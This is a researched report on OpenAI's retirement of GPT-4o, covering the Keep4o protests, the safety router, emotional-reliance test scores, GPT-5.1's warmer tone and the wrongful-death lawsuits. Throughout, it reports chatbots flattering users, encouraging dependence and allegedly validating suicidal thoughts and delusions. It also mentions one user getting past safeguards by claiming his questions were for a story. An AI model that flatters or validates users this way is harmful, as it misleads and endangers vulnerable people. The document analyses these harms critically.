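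Of the later posts that cited users' rights as a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 34 percent gave no other reason, the highest such share for any major reason in Wu's data. In 46 percent of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept some responsibility. In 42 percent they asked for access to GPT-4o, and in only about 1 percent did they want compensation.

However, people don't always state their real motives. About 13 percent of the posts with demands objected to the way others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or delusional. Someone who expects to be portrayed that way may write about consumer choice rather than the friend she has lost. Wu notes more generally that the posts contain only the reasons people chose to state in public.

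Posting surged when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August and again when it announced the final retirement. Reactance at losing a choice and fear of losing a companion would both produce that pattern, so the timing doesn't distinguish between them. A better test would be what people did once the choice was back. Those who had mainly wanted the choice could be content to see GPT-4o listed in the menu, while those who missed the model itself would go on talking to it every day.

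### The Replika precedent

Users of Replika, an AI companion app, had experienced something similar in 2023, when the app removed erotic role-play. Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, whose study Lai summarizes, found that users experienced the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. In a Harvard Business School study described by Keeman and Keeman, Replika users were more satisfied with their AI companion than with their close friends, and only close family ranked higher. About 37 percent called the companion their partner.

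The Replika case helps separate attachment from loss of competence as explanations for Keep4o. Replika's users had come for company, and probably few of them lost a tool for work. They grieved in much the same terms as GPT-4o's users, so a reaction like this doesn't require a loss of competence. But Replika's users also had no say in the change, so the case can't separate attachment from resentment at having the change forced on them.

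Naito compares both cases with two milder disputes, over safety filters in the image generator Stable Diffusion and over the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Those users complained mainly about creative limits, accuracy and cost. Naito concludes that a backlash is worse when people are more attached and when they can't undo the change. This is plausible, but it is based on four hand-picked cases with no stated measure of attachment. The GPT-4 case is also a poor match, because ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-3.5 after GPT-4 came out.

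A companion app invites people to form a bond, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general assistant and wanted it to have the warmth of a colleague. Many people still became attached to it, which suggests that a company can't prevent attachment just by changing what it calls its product.

### Warmth, competence or control

Each study of posts contains some measure of all three losses. They count different things, so the figures are best compared across a row.

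| Study | Warmth or relationship | Competence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai, share of hashtag posts | 27% | 4% (productivity) | 23% (plain loss of choice) |
| Naito, share of posts in both languages | 58% | 4% | 5% (criticism of how companies run such services) |
| Wu, share of posts with reasons | 37% (trust), 31% (style and quality) | 28% (no equivalent alternative) | 29% |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues, change after GPT-5 | −4.1 points (companionship) | +9.3 points | +6.8 points (removed features) |

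Among people who campaigned for GPT-4o, the loss of their relationship with the model came first, and the loss of control came a fairly close second. Naito's low figure for control is only weak evidence against this, because each post could have only one category, so a grieving user who also demanded a choice would count only under attachment. Competence came last in the two August samples. Wu's 28 percent may not be a real exception, because an alternative could fall short by being less capable or less kind.

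In the general Reddit forums, by contrast, people complained most about GPT-5's competence. The Keep4o campaigners, who had a particular attachment to GPT-4o, were therefore part of a much larger group of people disappointed with GPT-5. A more reliable GPT-5 could have pleased many people on Reddit without giving the campaigners what they wanted.

These percentages can't be used to estimate shares of ChatGPT's users, because some groups may have been more likely to post than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 million people had lost a companion and 20 million had lost a handy tool. If one in 1,000 people in the first group and one in 100,000 in the second posted under the hashtag, there would be 1,000 posts about companions and 200 about tools. Companionship would account for 83 percent of the posts, although fewer than 5 percent of the people affected had lost a companion. Collecting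 ten times as many posts would not correct this bias.

The studies sampled only people who posted, and as in April, satisfied users had no reason to. Even the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study amount to fewer than one for every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025. The percentages also count posts rather than people. Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts that Lai studied, and the accounts in Wu's study posted almost ten times each on average. Estimating how many users had lost a friend, a tool or a choice would require surveying a random sample of people who had been using GPT-4o, including those who never posted. OpenAI was best placed to do that in August 2025 because it knew who had used the model the week before.

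## OpenAI tries to restore warmth with limits, September to December 2025

The dispute over ChatGPT's manner continued after OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August, and by the end of that month the company was also under pressure to make the chatbot more careful. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide before he took his life in April, sued OpenAI. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Over the next four months it tried to make ChatGPT friendlier for most people and more cautious with anyone who seemed distressed or too attached. These aims conflicted in the emotional conversations that many Keep4o users wanted GPT-4o for.

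### A different model for emotional messages

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". For example, a sign of "acute distress" could trigger the switch. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they spend longer on the context of a message and, in its tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

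Some outside evidence supported the choice of a reasoning model. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* reported that researchers at Hugging Face tried more than 350 prompts and found that GPT-5 set fewer boundaries than o3, an older reasoning model. When users shared a vulnerability, GPT-5 suggested talking to another person half as often as o3 did.

Users noticed the switching on the last weekend of September. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user writing as Lex, reported that ChatGPT was passing prompts to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Turley confirmed the router on X in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. Lex dates the discovery to 27 September and Turley's reply to the next day. Turley wrote that OpenAI was testing the router on "sensitive and emotional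 topics", that it switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

As The Decoder pointed out, this covered far more than acute distress. For example, a woman who writes that she misses her late mother is sending an emotional message, but she may be in no danger. Lex's tests suggested that harmless personal prompts often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness.

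On 3 October, OpenAI changed where it sent sensitive messages. Those from people using GPT-5's automatic mode or a non-reasoning model now went to GPT-5 Instant, the fast default, which OpenAI had just retrained to recognize distress. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, so someone who paid for it because they found GPT-5 cold could still get an answer from GPT-5 Instant when they wrote about grief.

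### Why users saw a broken promise

On 8 August, Altman promised that Plus users could continue to use GPT-4o and that OpenAI would make it clearer which model was answering (Willison preserved the text). In mid-September, he repeated the principle of treating adult users like adults. Less than two weeks later, subscribers learned that OpenAI was overriding their choice of model in some conversations and that they could not turn this off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield reported that one subscriber called the model picker "basically UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a home without children.

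OpenAI had kept the first promise in a narrow sense. GPT-4o was still in the menu, and it still answered any message the router didn't send to another model. That was enough for someone who used it to draft marketing copy, but not for someone who had chosen it as a confidant, because the router switched models in the conversations she cared about most. OpenAI did worse on the second promise, since users had to ask which model had replied, and they would only ask if they already suspected a switch. The charge of secrecy was only partly fair. OpenAI had announced the routing almost four weeks earlier, though for a much smaller set of conversations.

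Complaints about harmless messages being rerouted are to be expected with any detector of rare events. OpenAI later estimated that about 50 in every 100,000 messages (0.05 percent) contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a detector catches 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other messages. It would reroute about 1,000 harmless messages along with the 45, so about 96 percent of the switches would be unnecessary. A company that wants to miss very few people in danger will therefore interrupt many users who are fine.

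OpenAI could answer that giving a user one stiff reply after a needless switch is better than missing a crisis that could end in death. GPT-4o also seems poorly suited to such messages, since it scored lower on crisis detection in Keeman and Keeman's later test. Many experts and users welcomed the router, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, and OpenAI had given itself 120 days to improve the new safeguards. But OpenAI didn't need to hide the switch. It could have kept both the safeguard and Altman's promise of transparency by naming the model in a line above the reply.

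### How many people were too attached

OpenAI published its first estimate of emotional reliance among all its users on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users and 0.03 percent of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. The share fits Altman's guess in August that "way under" 1 percent of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot.

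To get the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides that separate healthy use from warning signs, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Its safety team then analyzed a statistical sample of conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not publish the sample size or a margin of error, and it warned that the numbers might change substantially as its methods improved.

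The true figure could be several times lower or higher. If 400,000 users (0.05 percent) were too attached, and the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else, OpenAI would still have seen about 0.15 percent. If the system wrongly flagged no one but missed half the cases, the real number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

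The estimate is also weekly, so more people may show such signs over a year. It covers all of ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for people who had chosen GPT-4o. Such a figure would have helped settle whether GPT-4o's remaining users were unusually dependent.

### What the October update improved

OpenAI claimed that in live traffic the retrained GPT-5 Instant broke OpenAI's guidelines on emotional reliance about 80 percent less often than the 15 August version. It also tested both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The share of replies that an automated grader judged compliant rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

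The August version, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to the protests, failed the test almost half the time. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around conversations its existing models handled badly. Such a test will also usually make a newer model look good.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped with the work by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach. In a review of 507 replies to people who seemed emotionally reliant, the clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The automated test had found about 95 percent fewer failures than with the August GPT-5, which OpenAI considered better than GPT-4o on emotional reliance. The two tests used different conversations,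 but the wide gap suggests that the automated grader was more lenient.

The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was undesirable. If they called about half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate agreement.

OpenAI illustrated its aim with a sample reply to a user who says she prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks her, says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations easier. The reply is warm but does not validate her preference. On the same day, OpenAI wrote this aim into the Model Spec in a section called "Respect real-world ties", set at the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override. The February rule that ChatGPT should sound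 like a colleague had been only a guideline.

Outside tests of GPT-5 were encouraging but found weaknesses in the areas that mattered most for users attached to the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists in which GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not identify harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found large improvements, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

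### "Code Orange"

Two weeks before it published the October figures, OpenAI signaled that it would loosen some restrictions. In a 14 October post, reproduced in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" and conceded that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. He said OpenAI had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and verified adults would later be able to have erotic conversations with it.

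That same month, Turley sent OpenAI's staff the "Code Orange" message. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the company's approach to engagement in general, but the Times printed no reply from OpenAI to the memo itself. She said OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help people "thrive and reach their goals" and repeated the company's August argument that return visits show a product is useful.

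The memo is good evidence of commercial pressure, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to trade safety for growth. The newspaper quoted Turley's words about competition but only paraphrased his remark about the safer version. A target for daily users also doesn't directly reward the worst kind of dependence. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for eight hours counts once, the same as someone who asks for a recipe, and is probably a daily user already. OpenAI could reach the target only by getting occasional users to come back more often. Faster answers or better search might do that, but a more likable manner for everyone was an obvious option, and the company had seen in April that it worked.

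### GPT-5.1 and its successor

On 12 November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as "warmer by default". *GPT‑5.1* (2025) said users had told the company that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. This time, OpenAI let paying users keep choosing the old version, GPT-5, for three months, and it promised plenty of notice before retiring models in future.

The announcement showed replies from the old and new models side by side. When a user asks for relaxation tips, GPT-5 gives him a list. GPT-5.1 Instant gives a similar list, but first addresses him by name, says "I've got you" and tells him his stress is normal. In another example, a user has spilled coffee on herself before a meeting and wonders whether everyone took her for an idiot. Both models reassure her that people barely notice such things. GPT-5 also suggests a stain pen and a spare top for next time. GPT-5.1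 Thinking leaves out the practical advice and tells her that the mishap made her more likable and that she had shown "resilience".

Mowshowitz thought this reply brought back GPT-4o's flattery. In *GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes* he accepted the reassurance but objected to the claims about competence and likability, which he called "outright problematic glazing" (slang for excessive praise). He also considered it a bad sign that OpenAI had presumably picked the example as one of its best. The contrast with GPT-5 was smaller than he suggested, since GPT-5 had also called the user "competent, not clumsy", though only in passing. Praise made up much of GPT-5.1's reply, even though the model had almost no information about the user.

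Keep4o users were unhappy for nearly the opposite reason. Those Mowshowitz cites complained of censorship, "therapy-speak" and a loss of authentic voice. One also missed GPT-5, which she had not liked when it came out. When OpenAI took questions on Reddit, criticism of its model policy and safety rules dominated the session. The company posted 59 replies to about 1,100 comments and did not answer most of the popular ones, which tended to be hostile.

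OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December and soon adjusted its tone too. On 22 January 2026 it rewrote the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational". On 10 February, three days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, it updated the model again to make its tone "more measured and grounded". OpenAI's release notes give no sycophancy or reliance score for either change, so outsiders can't tell whether the January version had become too agreeable or just too chatty.

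### Did warmth return without validation?

By the time it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests, and the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledged a "slight regression" from the October model. The November figures below come from a copy of OpenAI's results on the website of the vendor OwnYourAI. The copy lacks column headings, but only the column order used here fits OpenAI's written description.

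| Model | Emotional reliance score, October test | Emotional reliance score, November test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 0.785 |

Higher scores are better. The same August model scored much higher in November than in October, so OpenAI must have changed the test or the grading. Only scores within a column are comparable.

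The failure rate on these hard cases rose almost fourfold with GPT-5.1 Instant, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent, although the equivalent drop in score, from 0.986 to 0.945, looks minor. The new model was still far better than the August one, which had failed 31 percent of the time. Early measurements in live traffic also suggested a decline for GPT-5.1 Instant, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard cases but clearly better in live use, perhaps because the hard cases are mostly very long conversations that OpenAI seeds with bad replies from older models.

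It seems that OpenAI had made ChatGPT warmer than in October with only slightly worse scores for emotional reliance, and had kept most of the improvement since August. The GPT-5.1 report doesn't show whether the warmth also brought back undeserved agreement, because it includes no sycophancy score, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-5 three months earlier. The reliance scores don't measure this, since a model can urge a lonely user to call her friends and still tell the dog groomer to take out her loan. They are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI disclosed "vanishingly little detail" about what its tests contain, as Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*.

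### Letting users set the tone

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI also expanded the preset personalities it had introduced in August to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. A trial that began the same week let some users adjust how warm and concise replies were and how many emojis they contained. By January, the warmth and emoji controls were in the regular settings. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities* (2025) explains that a preset changes the instructions that accompany each prompt, but not the underlying model.

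Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that no single default can suit more than 800 million users, because some want neutral, direct answers and others want empathy. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) dismissed ChatGPT's displays of feeling as "phony" but called the personality setting the best feature OpenAI had added all year.

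A setting may also be a better guide to what people want than a thumbs-up, because they can choose a personality in advance, with a clear head, and change it if they tire of it. One woman who commented on Simo's post wrote that ChatGPT was something like a friend to her, and that it had helped her recover from psychological abuse and left her with more patience for other people. She added that the safety router had too often got in the way. If she is right about the chatbot's effect on her, a company that denied her a warm one would harm her.

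Simo described the main danger herself when she wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, which would clearly be a bad idea. A menu lets people select constant agreement, and those who most want it may be the ones it harms most.

Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are heavily attached, which matches OpenAI's 0.15 percent, and that 80 percent of them choose the Friendly preset, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Friendly would then have about 200,900 users, of whom 1,200 are heavily attached. More than 99 percent of those who chose it would be fine, so abolishing the preset would annoy a great many people to protect a few. Yet four-fifths of the people at risk would be using it. (The invented shares may also be too optimistic about who is at risk. Mental health professionals told the Times that 5 to 15 percent of the population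 may be prone to delusional thinking.)

The case for the personality menu therefore depends heavily on whether a friendlier preset changes only the tone or also makes the model more likely to encourage dependence. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties and its router are supposed to apply to every personality, so the choice would be fairly safe if both work. But the GPT-5.1 report gives scores only for each model, not for each preset.

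OpenAI also weakened the argument that users choose their settings calmly and deliberately, because ChatGPT can offer to update a user's preferences during a conversation when she asks for a certain tone. Someone who asks for gentleness on a very bad night may accept, and the setting will then apply to all her chats, including one about a loan.

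## The final retirement of GPT-4o and the lawsuits over it, 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A week earlier, it had rewritten GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make that model more conversational. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed GPT-4o as planned. By then, families were suing the company, alleging that GPT-4o had validated a relative's delusions or suicidal thoughts and asking courts to hold OpenAI liable for releasing it.

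### Fifteen days' notice

OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove four models, but it explained at length only why it was removing GPT-4o. It said it had brought the model back in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to the company, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used. The announcement did not mention lawsuits or harm to users.

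Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, although OpenAI withdrew the version closest to ChatGPT's within days.

Fifteen days was hardly the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised in August. OpenAI had given users twice as long to prepare for the loss of Standard Voice, and about three months for the loss of GPT-5. In a livestream in late October, Altman had said that GPT-4o would stay available to paying adults, at least for now, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. A month later, an OpenAI spokesperson said there was "no schedule" for removing it from ChatGPT, according to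 the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Neither statement was a commitment, but subscribers who heard them could reasonably have expected more than two weeks' notice.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day before Valentine's Day, apparently by adding it to a removal it had already planned. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* traced the date to an earlier retirement schedule, and OpenAI's notice confirms that it had already announced GPT-5's retirement, which was due three months after GPT-5.1 launched on 12 November. Some users had romantic relationships with the chatbot, and many called the timing a cruel joke. The Keep4o campaigners pointed out that a US senator had given OpenAI until the same day to answer questions about its finances.

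### How many people is 0.1 percent?

OpenAI did not say which total it had used to calculate the 0.1 percent, so outside estimates of the number of people varied widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, took 0.1 percent of an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. The Wall Street Journal said the number could be in the hundreds of thousands. The Keep4o campaigners believed the percentage was of all roughly 800 million users, which would be about 800,000 people.

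The lowest estimate is slightly too low if ChatGPT really had 800 million weekly users. Each of them used it on at least one day of the week, so the daily average was at least a seventh of 800 million, or about 114 million. Since 0.1 percent of that is 114,000, the true number of daily GPT-4o users was probably between 114,000 and 800,000.

Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who could was higher. SiliconANGLE's August count of about 5 million subscribers gives a first estimate. That count may be far too low, since 5 million people paying $20 a month would bring in only $1.2 billion a year, a small part of the $20 billion OpenAI expected. The table therefore includes a second, invented figure five times as high.

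| GPT-4o users per day | Share of 5 million subscribers | Share of 25 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 114,000 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 16% | 3.2% |

The campaigners were right that the 0.1 percent figure understated the share of paying customers who used GPT-4o. But even by the highest estimate in the table, only one in six subscribers chose it on a given day.

A daily count also misses people who used the model only on some days. If the typical GPT-4o user chose it three days a week, there would be about 2.3 (7/3) times as many weekly users as daily users. OpenAI had also made GPT-4o harder to use before it cited low use as a reason to remove it. Subscribers had to select the model in a submenu for every new chat, and OpenAI's safety router could still send their messages to another model.

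PiunikaWeb (2026) cited a much higher figure from an unnamed October report, in which 47 percent of paying users said they subscribed mainly for access to GPT-4o. With 5 million subscribers, that would be 2.35 million people, about three times the highest estimate of daily users. With 25 million, it would be almost 12 million. It seems more likely that the survey reached an unusual group of users than that so many people paid for a model they seldom used.

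### The second protest

By 2 February, more than 13,000 people had signed a petition to save GPT-4o. Before the removal, more than half a dozen petitions had gathered over 20,000 signatures between them. One demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Users planned demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. One Reddit user, quoted in TechRadar's *‘Time to cancel’*, wrote, "We brought 4o back last time. We'll bring it back again."

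During Altman's appearance on a live podcast on 6 February, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't discuss the retirement, but he said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". Some users tried to build a replacement by training another model on GPT-4o's answers from the API.

The campaign had become more organized since August. In a press release on 10 February, the campaigners demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o, apologize and publish the model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone with enough computing power run it. They said subscribers would cancel together on 13 February if OpenAI did not comply. They also accused OpenAI staff of mocking them, citing an employee's public invitation to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach on the day OpenAI removed the model.

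As evidence that GPT-4o was good for people, the campaigners cited their own survey of 604 users, in which only 1 percent reported that their social lives had got worse. People whom the chatbot had isolated or deluded would have been unlikely to answer a survey from a campaign to save it, so the survey shows little about users in general. The campaigners also cited Lai's study as proof that people who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the protest, but Lai studied only posts by people who had already joined.

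Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He called its removal "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that the removal could lead some users to take their own lives. The Decoder also said, in *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, that the shutdown might destabilize the people most attached to the model.

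The protest had many of the same participants as in August, but the circumstances had changed.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Who lost GPT-4o | Free and paying users | Paying users who still selected it |
| Main replacement | GPT-5, before OpenAI made it warmer | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth |
| Other changes at the time | New router, menu and message limits | Removal of several other older models |
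| OpenAI's response | Promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back | Went ahead |

In Wu's data, the Keep4o hashtag was busiest around the February retirement, so a quieter campaign can't explain why OpenAI went ahead. But the campaigners were largely on their own by then, whereas in August they had been part of a much larger group of users annoyed by a broken router and stricter limits.

### Why OpenAI did not give in again

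OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it and its successors were now warm enough. Others have pointed to the notice period and the lawsuits. People outside the company can only infer how much each of these mattered.

The small number of users is probably the strongest of the four explanations. In August, OpenAI had to guess how many subscribers would leave over GPT-4o. Restoring the model gave the company almost six months of data on who chose it. If all 800,000 people in the highest estimate had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year, or about 1 percent of the revenue it expected. With 114,000 people, the loss would have been about $27 million. OpenAI could afford either loss, so the threatened strike gave users little leverage.

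The successor models seem to have appealed to the protesters less than OpenAI hoped. Many found GPT-5.2 cold and blamed the guardrails OpenAI had added to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. The improvements may have satisfied people who had already left GPT-4o and so had no reason to protest. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, which it had been recommending, on 11 March, so a subscriber who switched to it from GPT-4o on 13 February had to switch again within four weeks.

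The notice period probably explains little, because users considered it another broken promise. But it did spare them the shock of losing the model overnight and gave them time to save conversations or try a replacement.

The evidence about legal exposure is indirect. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. That is a safety reason and doesn't prove the officials were worried about being sued, but a company that worries about harming users will usually worry about liability too. Altman had already said in the October livestream that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", which would be awkward to explain to a jury if OpenAI had kept selling the model for years.

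OpenAI published its notice one day before a California judge allowed the lawsuits over GPT-4o to proceed together. *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, called this "no coincidence". OpenAI could have planned the timing, because the court had set the hearing date in December. However, the removal date matched GPT-5's schedule, and two weeks' notice would have fallen close to the hearing anyway. OpenAI also left the model available to developers and, for seven more weeks, to some business customers. If it mainly wanted to limit its liability, it apparently thought the danger came from private conversations with ChatGPT.

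The safety concerns would also explain why OpenAI gave only commercial reasons in public, since saying that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep would have helped the families suing the company. This is speculation, but it fits the difference between the announcement and what insiders described.

### What the families allege

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the 16-year-old's death. According to The Federal's *Parents sue OpenAI, Sam Altman, allege ChatGPT enabled son's suicide*, he first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI knew excessive validation, imitated empathy and memory of past chats could endanger vulnerable users, but launched GPT-4o anyway.

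Seven more lawsuits followed in November. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's release and limiting its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). The accusation concerns the original launch in May 2024. It resembles the Times' account of OpenAI overriding its testers before the April 2025 update, but the two decisions were separate, and proof that OpenAI rushed one would not establish that it rushed the other.

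The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the eight cases, based on a motion by the plaintiffs. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and three concern other injuries. In four of the death cases, the families rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law that protects people can itself count as negligence. They cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Proving deliberateness may be difficult, since the families would presumably need evidence of what people at OpenAI intended, and a chatbot's replies alone can't provide it.

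More broadly, the plaintiffs claim that GPT-4o was a defective product. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brought more than half of the cases, says one of the model's defects was a tendency to flatter users to gain their trust, keep them talking and make them emotionally dependent. OpenAI described excessive flattery in April 2025 as a mistake in one update, but the plaintiffs say it was part of the design.

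The Wall Street Journal's reporting offers some support for this. People involved in training GPT-4o told the newspaper that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to the model on their preferences, and that OpenAI credited the model with large increases in daily users. But their account doesn't show that OpenAI wanted anyone to become dependent on the model, or knew that they would.

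In some cases, ChatGPT's agreement with a user allegedly harmed someone else, who never saw the conversation and couldn't give it a thumbs-down. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his belief that his mother was spying on him. In a case from April 2026, a woman alleges that a stalker used GPT-4o to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as dangerous and sent them to her family and clients. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

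The Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, had collected about 300 cases of delusions by February 2026, and most involved GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably appear in most such cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A fair comparison would need the number of cases per million users of each model.

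### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its court filing, it argued that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It also said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had tried to get around its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

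These facts and the family's account may both be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and validate a user's despair in the next, and someone who gets both kinds of message hundreds of times may take in only the kind he wants to hear. The argument about misuse is weaker because OpenAI knew people confided in the product, though it is stronger if Raine gave false reasons for his questions. According to The Federal's summary of the complaint, he told ChatGPT that he needed the information for a story.

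Causation is the harder question in nearly all of these cases. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 percent of its users have conversations in a given week that show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which NPR calculated would be more than 1.35 million people. Among so many people in distress, some would die even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some might live because of it, as Estrella says he did. The number of deaths therefore can't show what effect GPT-4o had. The families have to show that effect from the conversations, which are at least an unusually complete record of what the chatbot told the person.

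OpenAI may also have legal defenses that don't depend on the facts of any one death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a guide from the defense side, discusses Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment, which protects speech. The plaintiffs argue that neither covers their claims, because they object to how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, not to content that someone else posted.

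A federal court in Florida let similar claims proceed in May 2025 against Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot, but left open whether a chatbot is a "product". The parties settled before the court could decide whether the chatbot had caused the harm. In December, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company because New York law requires a physical injury. California law may differ, but the ruling suggests that people who suffered delusions and survived could have a harder case than families of people who died.

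### What the courts have decided

The California judge's decision at the end of January was procedural. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the preliminary stages of lawsuits that raise common questions, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over, but each family must still prove its own case. The coordination order, entered in February, covered twelve lawsuits, though the Wall Street Journal and the plaintiffs' lawyers had counted thirteen. The judge declined to include one case for the time being (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026), which may explain the difference.

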